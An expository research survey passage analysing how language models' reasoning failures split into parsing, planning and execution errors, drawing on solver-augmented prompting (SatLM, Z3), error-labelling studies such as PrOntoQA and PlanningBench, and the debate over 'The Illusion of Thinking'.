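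The logic results are harder to interpret because Z3 chooses the order of the deductions as well as carrying them out. Using the solver raises GPT-4o Mini's accuracy on ContextHub from 59.2% to 90.7%, but this gain comes from avoiding both planning errors and execution errors, in unknown proportions. Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" of a solver, which fits the data well enough but doesn't distinguish weak planning from weak execution.

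A change of tool can introduce new errors. On FOLIO, the solver did worse than chain of thought for all four models because 17% to 47% of the formulas were in a form that Z3 couldn't run. Sprague and colleagues replaced those answers with random guesses. For GPT-4o Mini, the share was 25%. FOLIO has three possible verdicts, so if a guess is right one time in three, the model was right on about 72% of the problems where its formulas did run, close to its 70.4% with chain of thought. Its apparent loss of eight points therefore comes mostly from syntax errors rather than worse reasoning.

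### A solver does the planning

To measure planning errors, we need an experiment in which Python and a solver compete on the same problems. Both compute reliably, but the model has to plan the steps only when it writes the Python program. Ye and colleagues ran this comparison in 2023 with SatLM, their declarative method. They used the same example problems in every prompt and took the model's single most likely output. With code-davinci-002 the accuracies in percent were:

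| Benchmark | Type of problem | Chain of thought | Python | SatLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade-school word problems | 62.7 | 72.7 | 71.8 |
| GSM-Sys | word problems with systems of equations | 46.5 | 43.4 | 69.4 |
| ALGEBRA | algebra textbook problems | 53.6 | 52.3 | 77.5 |
| CLUTRR | family relations | 40.8 | 58.9 | 68.3 |
| ProofWriter | proofs from facts and rules | 80.1 | 83.7 | 99.7 |
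| LSAT | law school admission test | 23.5 | not run | 35.0 |
| BoardgameQA | rules with conflicting conclusions | 60.7 | not run | 79.4 |

The two sets of word problems at the top give the clearest evidence. On GSM8K, the solver is no better than Python. The stories lay out the steps, so a model that understands the story already has a plan. GSM-Sys contains 547 GSM8K problems that people had solved with a system of equations. Ye and colleagues found them by searching the published solutions for phrases such as "let x be", and a check of one in ten hits found that about 80% were genuine. On these problems, Python is slightly worse than chain of thought, and the solver is 26 points better than Python.

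SatLM's failures give a rough estimate of how many of Python's failures come from planning. Z3 plans and calculates reliably, so nearly all of SatLM's failures should be parsing errors. SatLM fails on 28% of GSM8K problems and 31% of GSM-Sys problems. Python, where both parsing and planning can go wrong, fails on 27% and 57%. If the model parses equally well in both formats, planning errors account for almost none of Python's failures on GSM8K and for 26 points on GSM-Sys, close to half of its failures there. An experiment described below suggests that this assumption favors the solver.

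One problem that Ye and colleagues print in full concerns three friends who catch Pokemon. Together they have 339. Alex has 5 more than Stan, and Stan has 13 fewer than 4 times as many as Adelwolfe. How many does Stan have? The declarative version copies the three statements as equations, and the solver returns 147. A Python program in the usual style has to compute Stan's number from the given ones, which takes something like this:

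```python
stan = (4 * 339 - 4 * 5 - 13) / 9
```

The 9 does not appear in the story. To get it, the model has to express everyone's catch in terms of Stan's, multiply through by 4 and collect the terms before it writes the line. Instead, it wrote a program that treated 5, 4 and 13 as the numbers of Pokemon that Alex, Stan and Adelwolfe caught and put them into a formula with the wrong structure, so Python printed −94. The chain of thought mistakenly used X for both Stan and Adelwolfe and ended with 66.8 Pokemon, which it rounded down to 66.

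The example also shows why we should be careful with the 26 points. Ye and colleagues treat the Python failure as an incorrect chain of reasoning, but setting Alex's catch to 5 is arguably also a misreading of the sentence. An imperative program has no natural way to express "5 more than Stan" while Stan's number is still unknown, so the model must either rearrange the statement first or write something false.

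The gap between Python and the solver persisted in several checks. Ye and colleagues tried three sets of example problems, and SatLM led on GSM-Sys by 26 to 30 points with each. Majority voting over 40 outputs raised Python to 53.4% and SatLM to 80.9%, so it didn't narrow the gap as it had for arithmetic on GSM8K. Evidently the errors in the model's programs weren't just random slips in carrying out a plan that it usually got right.

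The size of the lead depended on the examples in the prompt. Python solved only 36.1% of GSM-Sys with the original PAL prompt, which contained no system of equations. When Ye and colleagues replaced one of the eight examples with a GSM-Sys problem, Python rose to 43.4% and chain of thought rose from 35.7% to 46.5%. Adding several such examples might have raised the scores further. A prompt could also have shown the model how to pass equations to SymPy, as some of Chen and colleagues' examples do. The experiment is therefore evidence about programs that lay out the steps in order, and much weaker evidence about Python as a language.

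He-Yueya and colleagues (2023) got a similar result on algebra with a different solver. In *Solving Math Word Problems by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Solvers*, they had a model write variables and equations for a program that handles only mathematics. They also collected the ALGEBRA dataset, which contains 222 textbook problems. According to Ye and colleagues, this method solved 76.3% of them, against 77.5% for SatLM and 52.3% for Python. The two solver methods used different example problems, so the small difference between them isn't meaningful. Both scored about 25 points higher than Python, which suggests that the benefit comes from leaving the algebra to a solver, whichever solver is used.

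Outside mathematics the evidence is more mixed. In CLUTRR the model reads a story and infers how two family members are related. The example problems needed two or three steps and the test problems up to ten. The solver beat Python by 9 points, but a fifth of the Python programs failed to run, so planning may explain little of the gap. In ProofWriter the model decides whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules, and the hardest version needs proofs five steps deep. The solver made almost no mistakes on that version, while Python was wrong on one problem in six.

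None of these problems requires much search. Linear equations have a standard method, and ProofWriter problems can be solved by applying the rules to the known facts. The LSAT questions are much more like the constraint problems in the earlier sections, but Ye and colleagues didn't test Python programs on them or on BoardgameQA. The evidence against Python therefore comes from arithmetic and simpler logic. On the LSAT questions, chain of thought scored 23.5%, barely better than guessing among five options. Three of the researchers each wrote a chain-of-thought prompt, and all three prompts scored about 20%. SatLM scored 35.0%, or 37.4% with majority voting, which was a record at the time. Even so, the model must have misdescribed most of the problems.

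The benefit also depends on the model. With code-davinci-001, a weaker version of Codex, SatLM solved only one percentage point more of GSM-Sys than Python prompting did (16.5% versus 15.5%), because a solver can't help a model that can't write the right constraints. With gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, Python prompting reached 51.2% and SatLM 63.4%. That 12-point lead is less than half of SatLM's lead with code-davinci-002.

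### Constraints without the solver

SatLM differs from chain of thought in two ways. The model writes down all the constraints before any solving starts, and a solver, Z3, then solves them. To separate the effects of these two differences, Ye and colleagues kept the constraints and removed Z3. In one variant, the model had to answer immediately after writing the constraints. In another, it solved them itself, in words.

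| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Sys | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 62.7 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Constraints, then immediate answer | 23.7 | 26.6 | 40.7 |
| Constraints, then reasoning in words | 63.2 | 54.5 | 48.9 |
| Constraints, then Z3 | 71.8 | 69.4 | 68.3 |

On GSM-Sys, SatLM scores 23 points higher than ordinary chain of thought. Eight of those points come from having the model write the constraints before solving them itself. The other 15 come from having Z3 solve them instead. On GSM8K, where the plan follows from the story, writing the constraints first makes no difference.

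Those eight points are the reason to doubt that a model parses equally well in every format. Ye and colleagues suspect that constraints are easier to write than a procedure because they stay closer to the problem's wording. To check this, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to its own outputs. Constraints were more probable than programs on GSM-Sys and CLUTRR and slightly less probable on GSM8K, and accuracy followed the same order on all three. This is weak support, since a model can assign high probability to a wrong output, but it suggests that parsing accounts for some of the 26-point gap between Python and the solver.

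The 15 points from Z3 still combine planning and execution, because the solver takes over both, and comparing accuracies can't separate the two any further. To separate them, Ye and colleagues read a sample of the failures. Most of those on GSM-Sys were planning errors, as the next section describes.

### When the solver returns no answer

SatLM can decline to answer when the solver doesn't find exactly one solution. On GSM-Sys it declined 10% of the problems. In 5.0% of all problems the constraints allowed more than one answer, in 2.4% they contradicted each other, and in 2.6% the text didn't run or the solver ran out of time. SatLM got 77.1% of the problems it answered right. The Python programs answered 95.8% of the problems, and only 45.2% of those answers were right.

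Most of that difference comes from SatLM's higher accuracy. Declining to answer some problems raises its own accuracy from 69.4% to 77.1% on the rest. The share of failures that go unnoticed may be more useful to a user deciding whether to trust an answer. On GSM-Sys, SatLM flagged about a third of its failures and Python about 7%. SatLM's other failures were definite but wrong answers, produced by constraints that were consistent but didn't match the problem.

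CLUTRR shows more clearly how the solver can detect misreadings. In 15.5% of the stories, the constraints contradicted each other, which happens easily when a model reverses one family relation. SatLM answered 76.0% of the questions, and 89.9% of those answers were right. The Python programs failed to run on 20.1% of the questions, so they answered about as many, but only 73.7% of those answers were right.

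Leaving a question unanswered when an attempt fails works well with voting over many attempts. On GSM8K, SatLM scores slightly lower than Python when each gets one attempt, partly because it leaves 7% of the questions unanswered. With voting over 40 attempts, at least one attempt nearly always produces constraints with a unique solution, and SatLM scores 84.8% to Python's 82.4%.

### The same comparison with models of 2025

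In *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models...*, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) compared chain of thought with solvers on much stronger models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-Reasoner. They allowed one attempt per problem, without voting or corrections, and replaced invalid formulas with a random guess. They did not test Python programs, so the solver again takes over both planning and execution.

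The solver had few errors left to fix on three standard benchmarks, and it changed each model's average accuracy by less than one point. GPT-5 solved 98.60% of the ProofWriter problems with chain of thought and 98.66% with a solver. With a few worked examples in the prompt, chain of thought reached 99.57%. Code-davinci-002 had reached 80.1% in Ye and colleagues' experiment, although their version of ProofWriter counted anything unprovable as false, while Wang and colleagues' version allowed "undetermined" as a third answer.

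The benchmark closest to the seating puzzle is LogicalDeduction, in which the clues fix the order of a few objects. One problem orders five vehicles at a car show, with clues like "The limousine is older than the sedan." Three of the four models solved all 300 problems by chain of thought in every run, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 99.67% on average. All four did slightly worse with the solver. For puzzles of this size, the planning errors that earlier models made have almost disappeared.

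To find problems that were still hard, Wang and colleagues generated their own. A program builds and checks a proof of a chosen length, and a language model then turns the facts and rules into a story, such as one about a baker and his cakes. The task is to decide whether a given statement is true, false or uncertain. With proofs of one or two steps, chain of thought got 95.3% right and the solver 96.0%. Their scores stayed close up to five steps, the longest proofs in the standard benchmarks. At 14 to 17 steps, chain of thought fell to 59.3% and the solver to 73.7%.

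The solver's accuracy declines because of parsing errors. Longer proofs need more formulas, and a single inconsistent name is enough to break the chain. Chain of thought loses a further 14 points to errors in planning or execution. At the greatest depth, it recognised 42.7% of the true statements and 29.4% of the false ones, but 94.1% of the uncertain ones. A model that doesn't finish a proof will tend to answer "uncertain", which is right whenever no proof exists. The pattern therefore looks more like unfinished proofs than random mistakes in the final answer. But the model may fail to finish a proof because it missed the next useful rule or because it applied a rule wrongly, and the figures don't separate the two.

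Wang and colleagues also had four language models classify 169 of GPT-5's chain-of-thought errors. The models attributed 76% to reasoning, 18% to invented facts and 6% to empty or garbled output. The reasoning category includes misread premises, invalid inferences and wrong final choices, so it mixes parsing, planning and execution errors.

Two kinds of distraction come closer to isolating planning. Wang and colleagues took problems with six to nine steps and added copies of the existing facts and rules with other people's names in them. These copies lengthen the text but offer few plausible wrong steps, and they had no consistent effect on either chain of thought or the solver. The researchers then added rules that open up alternative lines of reasoning but lead nowhere. As they added more of these, chain of thought fell from 83.0% to 77.0%, and the solver from 86.7% to 83.7%. Irrelevant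 rules make it harder to choose the next step of the right proof without making any step harder to carry out. The effect is modest, but we would expect it if part of the remaining difficulty lies in planning.

Wang and colleagues regard the solver's lead on these problems as an upper limit, because stories that start out as formulas are probably easier to turn back into formulas than ordinary text. The lead also requires the model to write formulas reliably. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in its family, solved 98.8% of the ProofWriter problems by chain of thought but only 45.0% with the solver. Some small versions of DeepSeek-R1 almost never produced valid input, because they kept trying to solve the problem in words after the prompt told them to translate it. Qwen3-32B, an open model of moderate size, gained 10 points from the solver on LogicalDeduction, while Gemma3-27B, which is nearly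 as large, lost 8.

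## Labelling the errors in written reasoning

When Python or a solver takes over a step, the gain in accuracy shows roughly how many failures that step caused, but not what went wrong in each one. To find out, researchers label each failed chain of thought with a cause. Most do this by hand, but some generate problems in such regular language that a program can check the reasoning sentence by sentence, and others use a second language model to assign the labels. The categories vary from paper to paper, and few match parsing, planning and execution exactly.

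### Word problems

Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions to GSM8K problems by LaMDA 137B, a Google model of the time. They wanted to know how to improve the model, so they sorted the solutions by the repair each one needed:

| Label | Repair needed | Failures out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator error | redo the arithmetic | 4 |
| Symbol mapping error | correct the equations and leave the words alone | 8 |
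| One step missing | add a single step | 11 |
| Semantic understanding error | rewrite much of the solution | 27 |

Only the calculator errors are clearly execution errors, and they make up 4 of the 50 failures, or 8%. In a separate measurement, Wei and colleagues had Python recompute the equations in LaMDA's chains of thought. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 14.3% to 17.8%, which removes about 4% of the failures. The two figures don't conflict, because 4 cases out of 50 are compatible with a true share anywhere from 3% to 19%.

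The larger categories mix parsing errors with planning errors, as an example from PaLM 62B, another Google model, shows. Stephen's groceries cost $40, and he pays a 25% fee, $3 for delivery and a $4 tip. The model adds only the fee and the delivery charge, and answers $53 instead of $57. Wei and colleagues label this as a missing step. The tip appears nowhere in the solution, so this could be a parsing error, if the model overlooked the tip in the question, or a planning error, if it read the tip but left it out of the plan.

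In the other example, Tracy cuts 4 feet of wire into 6-inch pieces, and the model multiplies 4 by 6 to get 24 pieces instead of 8. Wei and colleagues call this a semantic understanding error. But it is arguably a planning error, because the output contains no misread number and the model could have solved the problem by converting feet to inches and then dividing. An unknown number of the 27 semantic errors in the table may also be planning errors.

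In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) used three similar labels to test whether asking for a plan helps. They gave 100 random GSM8K problems to a version of GPT-3 with three instructions. The first was the usual "Let's think step by step." The second asked the model to understand the problem, devise a plan and carry it out. The third also told it to extract the relevant variables and their values, and to pay attention to the calculations.

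| Instruction | Failures | Calculation | Missing step | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 46 | 7 | 12 | 27 |
| Plan, then solve | 43 | 7 | 10 | 26 |
| Plan, then solve, with details | 39 | 5 | 7 | 27 |

The percentages in the paper's top row (7%, 12% and 27%) are shares of all 100 problems, not just the 46 failures. Of those failures, 15% were calculation errors, 26% missing steps and 59% semantic errors.

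The detailed instruction reduced missing steps from 12 to 7, a difference small enough to be chance, and raised accuracy on the full test set only from 56.4% to 59.3%. The number of semantic errors, which here include incoherent reasoning as well as misunderstood questions, didn't change. In another sample of 100 outputs, from the shorter planning prompt, 90 contained a plan. So it is easy to get a model to write a plan, but the plan may be no better than the one it would have followed anyway.

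*Achieving >97% on GSM8K* (2024) used prompts to apply the three labels to GPT-3.5's failures in a sample of 300 problems, and also found that semantic errors were the most common. This is good evidence that arithmetic wasn't the main difficulty in GSM8K for these models, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining difficulty was planning.

### Failures with the constraints already right

Ye and colleagues came closer to isolating planning by labelling failures of the variant in which the model writes the constraints and then solves them itself in words. They read 40 failures from each of three benchmarks, all cases in which Z3 had found the right answer. They counted a planning error if the chain of reasoning was wrong, and an execution error if the chain was right but a computation in it was wrong.

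| Benchmark | Planning errors | Execution errors | Points gained by using Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Sys | 72.5% | 27.5% | 14.9 |
| GSM8K | 42.5% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| CLUTRR | 47.5% | 52.5% | 19.4 |

Ye and colleagues write that most of the errors are planning errors. Their table supports this only for GSM-Sys, the word problems with systems of equations, where 29 of the 40 failures were planning errors. The count was 17 of 40 on GSM8K and 19 of 40 on CLUTRR, the family-relation puzzles. Samples of 40 leave a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so either kind of error could be more common on those two benchmarks. On GSM-Sys, planning errors would still be more than half of the failures at the low end of that margin.

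We can use these shares to divide up the solver's gain. On GSM-Sys, about 11 of the 15 points come from avoiding planning errors and 4 from avoiding execution errors. The split is about 4 and 5 points on GSM8K, and about 9 and 10 on CLUTRR. These estimates are rough because the gain is a net figure, but they fit the idea that planning matters most when a problem's wording doesn't give an order of steps.

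The 72.5% is a share of only those failures where Z3 found the right answer. The constraints in these cases were almost certainly right, so the selection excludes most parsing errors. The variant failed on 45.5% of GSM-Sys problems, and Z3's net gain equals only a third of those failures. If the labelled cases are representative of that third, planning errors alone explain about a quarter of all failures. In most of the other failures, Z3 couldn't get the right answer from the constraints either.

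The labelling rule probably also raises the share of planning errors on GSM-Sys, because it counts algebra slips as planning errors but misapplied kinship rules as execution errors. If both counted as execution errors, that share would fall, though we can't tell from the published figures by how much.

### Proofs that a program can check

A program can apply the same rule to every step of every solution more consistently than a human reader can. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) made this possible with PrOntoQA, a dataset whose problems and proofs are generated from a simple grammar. A program runs the grammar in reverse to turn each sentence of the model's output into a logical formula, then checks whether the formula follows from earlier ones.

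One problem concerns Fae, who is a cat. The text states, among other things, that cats are carnivores, that carnivores are not herbivorous, and that carnivores are mammals. The question is whether Fae is not herbivorous. The proof takes two deductions: Fae is a carnivore, so Fae is not herbivorous. After the first deduction, a model might continue in any of these ways:

| Next step | Valid? | Useful? |
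|---|---|---|
| Carnivores are not herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous | yes | yes |
| Carnivores are mammals, so Fae is a mammal | yes | no |
| Carnivores are cats, so Fae is a cat | no | no |

Fae is a mammal, but knowing this doesn't help answer the question. Saparov and He call a step misleading if it starts from statements in the correct proof and arrives at one outside it. A valid but misleading step is purely a planning error. An invalid step is an execution error, or a parsing error if the model gets a rule from the text wrong. The program also records whether the model skipped a step, which Saparov and He don't necessarily treat as a mistake.

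They tested several versions of GPT-3 on 400 problems for each of 48 combinations of settings. Each prompt also included eight solved problems. Most problems used invented words, such as "wumpus", or false statements about real animals, so that the model couldn't answer from general knowledge. Only the most capable version, the InstructGPT model text-davinci-002, did better than chance.

On the longest proofs with invented words, which took five steps, 93.2% of this model's steps were strictly valid, 2.4% were valid under a more powerful rule (such as concluding directly that cats are mammals), and 5.9% were invalid. These figures can't all be exact, because they add up to more than 100% and the paper also gives 93.2% as the share of steps that were both valid and useful. Still, well over 90% of the steps followed from what came before.

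Yet many proofs failed. Saparov and He looked for the first step in each failed proof that departed from the ideal proof. In the larger model's proofs, this step was valid but misleading far more often than it was invalid. Smaller models more often went wrong first by making an invalid step or skipping one. The larger model had therefore mostly overcome these execution errors, and its remaining failures usually began with a planning error.

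One failed proof shows how the two kinds of error can be connected. The model is told that Alex is a zumpus and must decide whether Alex is hot. It correctly moves up through four categories to "Alex is a dumpus." The rule that dumpuses are not hot would now finish the proof, but the model continues to vumpus and then to numpus, the top of the hierarchy. With no rule left to apply, it invents one ("Numpuses are jompuses"), which leads back down to zumpus, where it started. It ends by stating that Alex is feisty and answering "True". The invented rule is an invalid step, but the model would not have needed it if it had stopped at dumpus and applied the correct rule.

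The planning in PrOntoQA is very simple. Each category has at most one category directly above it, so the model only has to choose between moving up and stating a property of the current category. In problems like Alex's, moving up is the right choice at every point except the last, which may explain why the model so often overshot. It rarely recovered afterwards, and the further it strayed from the correct proof, the less likely it was to return.

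On five-step problems, the model also did much better when the text listed the rules in the order the proof uses them, and its accuracy fell to about chance when that order was reversed. As with word problems, the model had been getting part of the plan from the text.

Saparov and He then tried two remedies on 100 of these reversed problems, on which the model had produced acceptable proofs 54.5% of the time. Sampling 40 proofs and choosing the one with the highest combined probability gave 56%, and using solved examples that included wrong turns and recoveries gave 55%. Sampling should help if errors are random slips, but in one printed problem the model systematically favoured the wrong route, giving a wrong proof a higher probability than the correct one.

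These findings are for models from 2022. GPT-5 solves nearly all the problems in ProofWriter, a similar dataset, as noted in the previous section. PrOntoQA's more lasting contribution is a definition of planning errors that doesn't depend on a reader's judgement.

### Grid puzzles

Puzzles like the one with Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev need a different scheme, because solving them involves assumptions and elimination. In *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles*, Tyagi and colleagues (2024) split each step into a premise and a conclusion and judge the two separately. This gives four combinations of right and wrong, and a fifth category covers steps that reach no conclusion.

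They then look for the cause. A premise may come from a clue, an earlier conclusion or an assumption. It can be wrong because of an earlier mistake, which they call error propagation, or because the model made a wrong assumption. It can also contain too little information to support the conclusion. Among wrong conclusions, they distinguish propagated errors from wrong eliminations, in which the model fails to rule out every option that doesn't fit.

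For example, a model might correctly place Ana in seat 2 and then conclude that Ben, who sits next to her, is in seat 1. This is a wrong conclusion from a right premise, because Ben could also be in seat 3. If the model then finds no seat for Dev to the left of Ben and concludes that the puzzle is impossible, that is a wrong conclusion from a wrong premise. The scheme traces the second error back to the first, so it doesn't count them as independent.

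Labelling each step's premise and conclusion is less suited to finding planning errors. A model could write twenty correct deductions that bring it no closer to the answer, and each would count as a right premise with a right conclusion. PrOntoQA's program would flag the first of these deductions as misleading. Wrong assumptions are also hard to judge one step at a time. Trying Ana in seat 1 is a reasonable step in a search, and the error would be to keep her there after finding the contradiction.

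### Counts from stronger models

As models improved, researchers moved to harder problems and changed the categories. In *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023), readers checked GPT-4's solutions to 100 difficult exam problems. They found 34 conceptual errors, where the model failed to recall the concepts it needed; 15 errors in turning concepts into equations; 30 errors in algebra or arithmetic; and one misunderstood question. The other 20 solutions were flawless.

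Computation therefore accounts for 30 of the 80 flawed solutions, far more than in the GSM8K samples. But the category includes algebra, which Ye and colleagues counted as planning, so the same sign error could count as a computation error in one paper and a planning error in the other. The conceptual errors don't fit the scheme well either. A model that doesn't recall the relevant law of physics can't choose the right steps, but it lacks knowledge rather than planning skill.

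A year later, *Scheherazade* (2024) introduced a benchmark that joins math problems into longer chains with conditions between them. Its error analysis dropped the calculation category, because it found no such errors, and merged missing steps into a broader label, "wrong path". GPT-4o's errors were all misunderstandings, whereas o1-preview, an early reasoning model, made several kinds of error. The paper suggests that GPT-4o may have gone wrong too early for other kinds to appear.

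The share of execution errors depends just as much on who does the planning. St Sauver (2026), in *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short plans for GSM8K problems and gave them to LLaDA-8B, a much weaker model. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which means that it starts with a blank answer and fills in words all over it in repeated passes, where most models write from left to right. With the plans it solved 87.2% of the 1,319 problems. St Sauver classified the 169 failures by hand:

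| Label | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan, wrong math | 100 | 59.2% |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 18.3% |
| Wrong plan | 27 | 16.0% |
| No answer found in the output | 11 | 6.5% |

Excluding format failures and missing answers, execution errors outnumber planning errors by almost four to one. We should expect this when a strong model plans for a weak one on problems whose stories already suggest the steps. The figures are little evidence of how well LLaDA would plan by itself, and no evidence about puzzles that need search. The scheme also has no label for misreadings, so any parsing errors must be counted in the other categories.

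For current models on problems with many constraints, the largest count comes from Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PlanningBench*. Their 467 tasks ask for rosters, routes, timetables and similar arrangements, and an answer passes only if it meets every item on a checklist. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting passed 63.2% of the tasks, the best result of the 18 model versions tested. For 11 of these, Zhao and colleagues assigned each failure one main cause, leaving out refusals and blank answers. Here are three of them:

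| Main cause of failure | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation or assignment | 65.5% | 60.9% | 83.5% |
| Constraint omitted | 15.1% | 19.9% | 4.2% |
| Losing track of the state | 11.3% | 8.7% | 6.3% |
| Missing explanation | 4.6% | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| Wrong format | 3.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |

"Wrong calculation or assignment" is the most common cause for all 11, at 60.9% to 83.5%. The label covers numerical, scheduling, allocation and logical errors together, so it doesn't separate execution errors from planning errors. If a hospital roster gives one nurse two overlapping shifts, for example, the model may have worked out the end of the first shift wrongly, which is an execution error. Or its assignments earlier in the week may have left no other nurse available, and it failed to go back and change them, which is a planning error.

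For GPT-5.4, execution errors could account for between 11% and 77% of the failures, with the low figure counting only lost state. Planning errors could account for anywhere from almost none to two thirds. The omitted constraints are easier to interpret, since most are probably parsing errors. They are still the main cause of 15% to 20% of failures in the two strongest of these models.

### Several errors in one solution

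Giving each failure a single label works only if each failure has a single cause. When a solution contains both a wrong plan and a wrong sum, different readers may choose different labels. Progress on one kind of error can also make another look more common. *Masked Thought* (2024), which tests a way of training models on partly hidden solutions, used GPT-4 to label errors with Wei and colleagues' categories. The training reduced misunderstandings and incoherent steps, but some minor errors became more frequent. The paper's explanation is that minor errors may appear only once a model has understood the question. A rising share of execution errors therefore doesn't show that execution has got worse.

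A common approach is to count only the first error. Kumar and Cohen (2026) do this in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, for puzzles in which the model writes a list of moves and a program checks each one against the rules. If a move goes through a wall, for example, the position after it is undefined, so any later errors are consequences of that move.

But the result depends on what the checker counts as an error. In the proof about Alex, a checker that looks only for invalid steps would mark the invented rule about numpuses and report an execution error. PrOntoQA's program marks the valid but useless step before it and so reports a planning error.

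Kumar and Cohen partly address this problem by also recording whether the moves reach the goal. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 46% of DeepSeek V3's answers broke no rules once the prompt contained Kumar and Cohen's corrected examples, but only 20% solved the puzzle. The remaining 26% of answers failed using only legal moves, so a count of broken rules would miss them. The 54% that broke a rule may also include planning errors, if a bad but legal move came before the illegal one.

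### Reasoning that didn't produce the answer

Every label so far assumes that the written steps led to the answer. Wei and colleagues checked 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions to GSM8K and found sound reasoning in 49. The exception was a problem in which 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third leave to swim, another third leave to eat, and the question is how many are still sunbathing. The model calculated that each group had 12 penguins and gave 12 as the answer, which is correct, but it never subtracted the two groups from 36. Lucky answers like this are rare when the answer can be any number, but Wei and colleagues warn that they are much more common in multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

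Logic benchmarks mostly ask questions of that kind. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) describes ProofWriter solutions in which the model seems to pick a rule by matching keywords, or invents a fact that isn't in the text, and still reaches the right answer. Saparov and He found a similar shortcut in an early version of PrOntoQA. The model could predict the answer almost perfectly by checking whether the property in the question appeared in the text, so they had to add a misleading sentence to every problem. If a model can get the right answer without its written steps, it may also get a wrong answer for reasons that those steps don't show.

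One way to test the connection is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) uses this method. In one problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The experimenters take the model's solution, change Daisy's $175 to $173, and let the model continue. If it answers with a total of $398, it has used the written number. If it gives the correct total of $400 without mentioning the mistake, the answer must have come from somewhere other than the written steps.

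Planning errors are harder to test this way than arithmetic errors. An experimenter can alter the written result of a sum, but a model seldom writes down the options it didn't take. When a solution to the seating puzzle begins with Ana, the text doesn't show whether the model considered starting with Cleo.

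## Experiments that supply the plan or check the moves

We can't always tell a bad plan from bad execution by labeling a model's written reasoning. Experimenters can instead do part of the work for the model. In the seating puzzle, we could tell it to place Cleo first, then Ben, Ana and Dev. If it still gets the seats wrong, it must be making mistakes within the steps. Or a program could work out which seats the conditions still allow and offer the model only those. If the model still fails to solve the puzzle, it is choosing badly among correct steps.

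Each inference depends on a condition. A supplied plan must specify what to do next, because a model that is only told to search still has to do the planning. A program that checks the moves must not remove anything that planning needs, such as a record of what the model has already tried. Some of the best-known experiments fail to meet one of these conditions.

### Four puzzles that grow

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase one piece at a time. A simulator checked every move in each answer.

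| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed | Size at which accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | about 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, never moving backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 | about 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | get n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat | grows roughly in line with n | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
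| Blocks World | restack n blocks in a given order, moving only top blocks | grows roughly in line with n | 30 blocks |

In River Crossing, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The boat held two people in puzzles with up to three actor-agent pairs, and three people in puzzles with more pairs.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Shojaee and colleagues also ran versions of Claude and DeepSeek without the long reasoning. These did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, fell behind on medium ones, and failed along with the reasoning models on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

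Shojaee and colleagues then supplied the plan by adding the recursive solution for Tower of Hanoi to the prompt as pseudocode, so that the model only had to carry it out. The solution is to move all disks but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest to its target, and move the others on top of it. With three disks, this takes 3 + 1 + 3 moves. Accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks as without the pseudocode. This surprised the researchers, because finding a solution should take much more computation than following one.

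The result is less surprising if the models could already produce the recursion, which appears in many programming courses. In that case the prompt gave them nothing new, and their errors came from carrying out the recursion, which is harder than it looks. With eight disks, the first instruction, to move seven disks to the spare peg, expands into 127 moves, and the model has to keep track of its place among nested, unfinished instructions.

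When critics raised this point, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again saw no real improvement. But the pseudocode they supplied is a backtracking search over every possible slide and jump. A model that follows it still has to find the route by trial and error, and may go through many more positions than the 24-move solution does. So the Checker Jumping test doesn't isolate execution, and only the Hanoi test supplied a plan in this report's sense.

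### What the replies established

Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus. The comment makes three main objections.

One objection concerns the length of the answers. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take some 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000, which is over the limit, so no model could have listed the moves for the largest towers. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen suggests that models choose to stop early, and cites an output in which a model broke off "to avoid making this too long".

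Early stopping can't fully explain the collapse, because the simulator found wrong moves as well as missing ones. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Random token selection doesn't explain the collapse either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk attempts with the usual randomness, but it failed at that size when Shojaee and colleagues had it always choose the most probable token.

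A constant error rate per move doesn't fit well either. It would put the first mistake at about the same move for every tower, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks and failed before move 50 with 12. Perhaps the error rate rose with the larger towers because the models wrote less reasoning for them.

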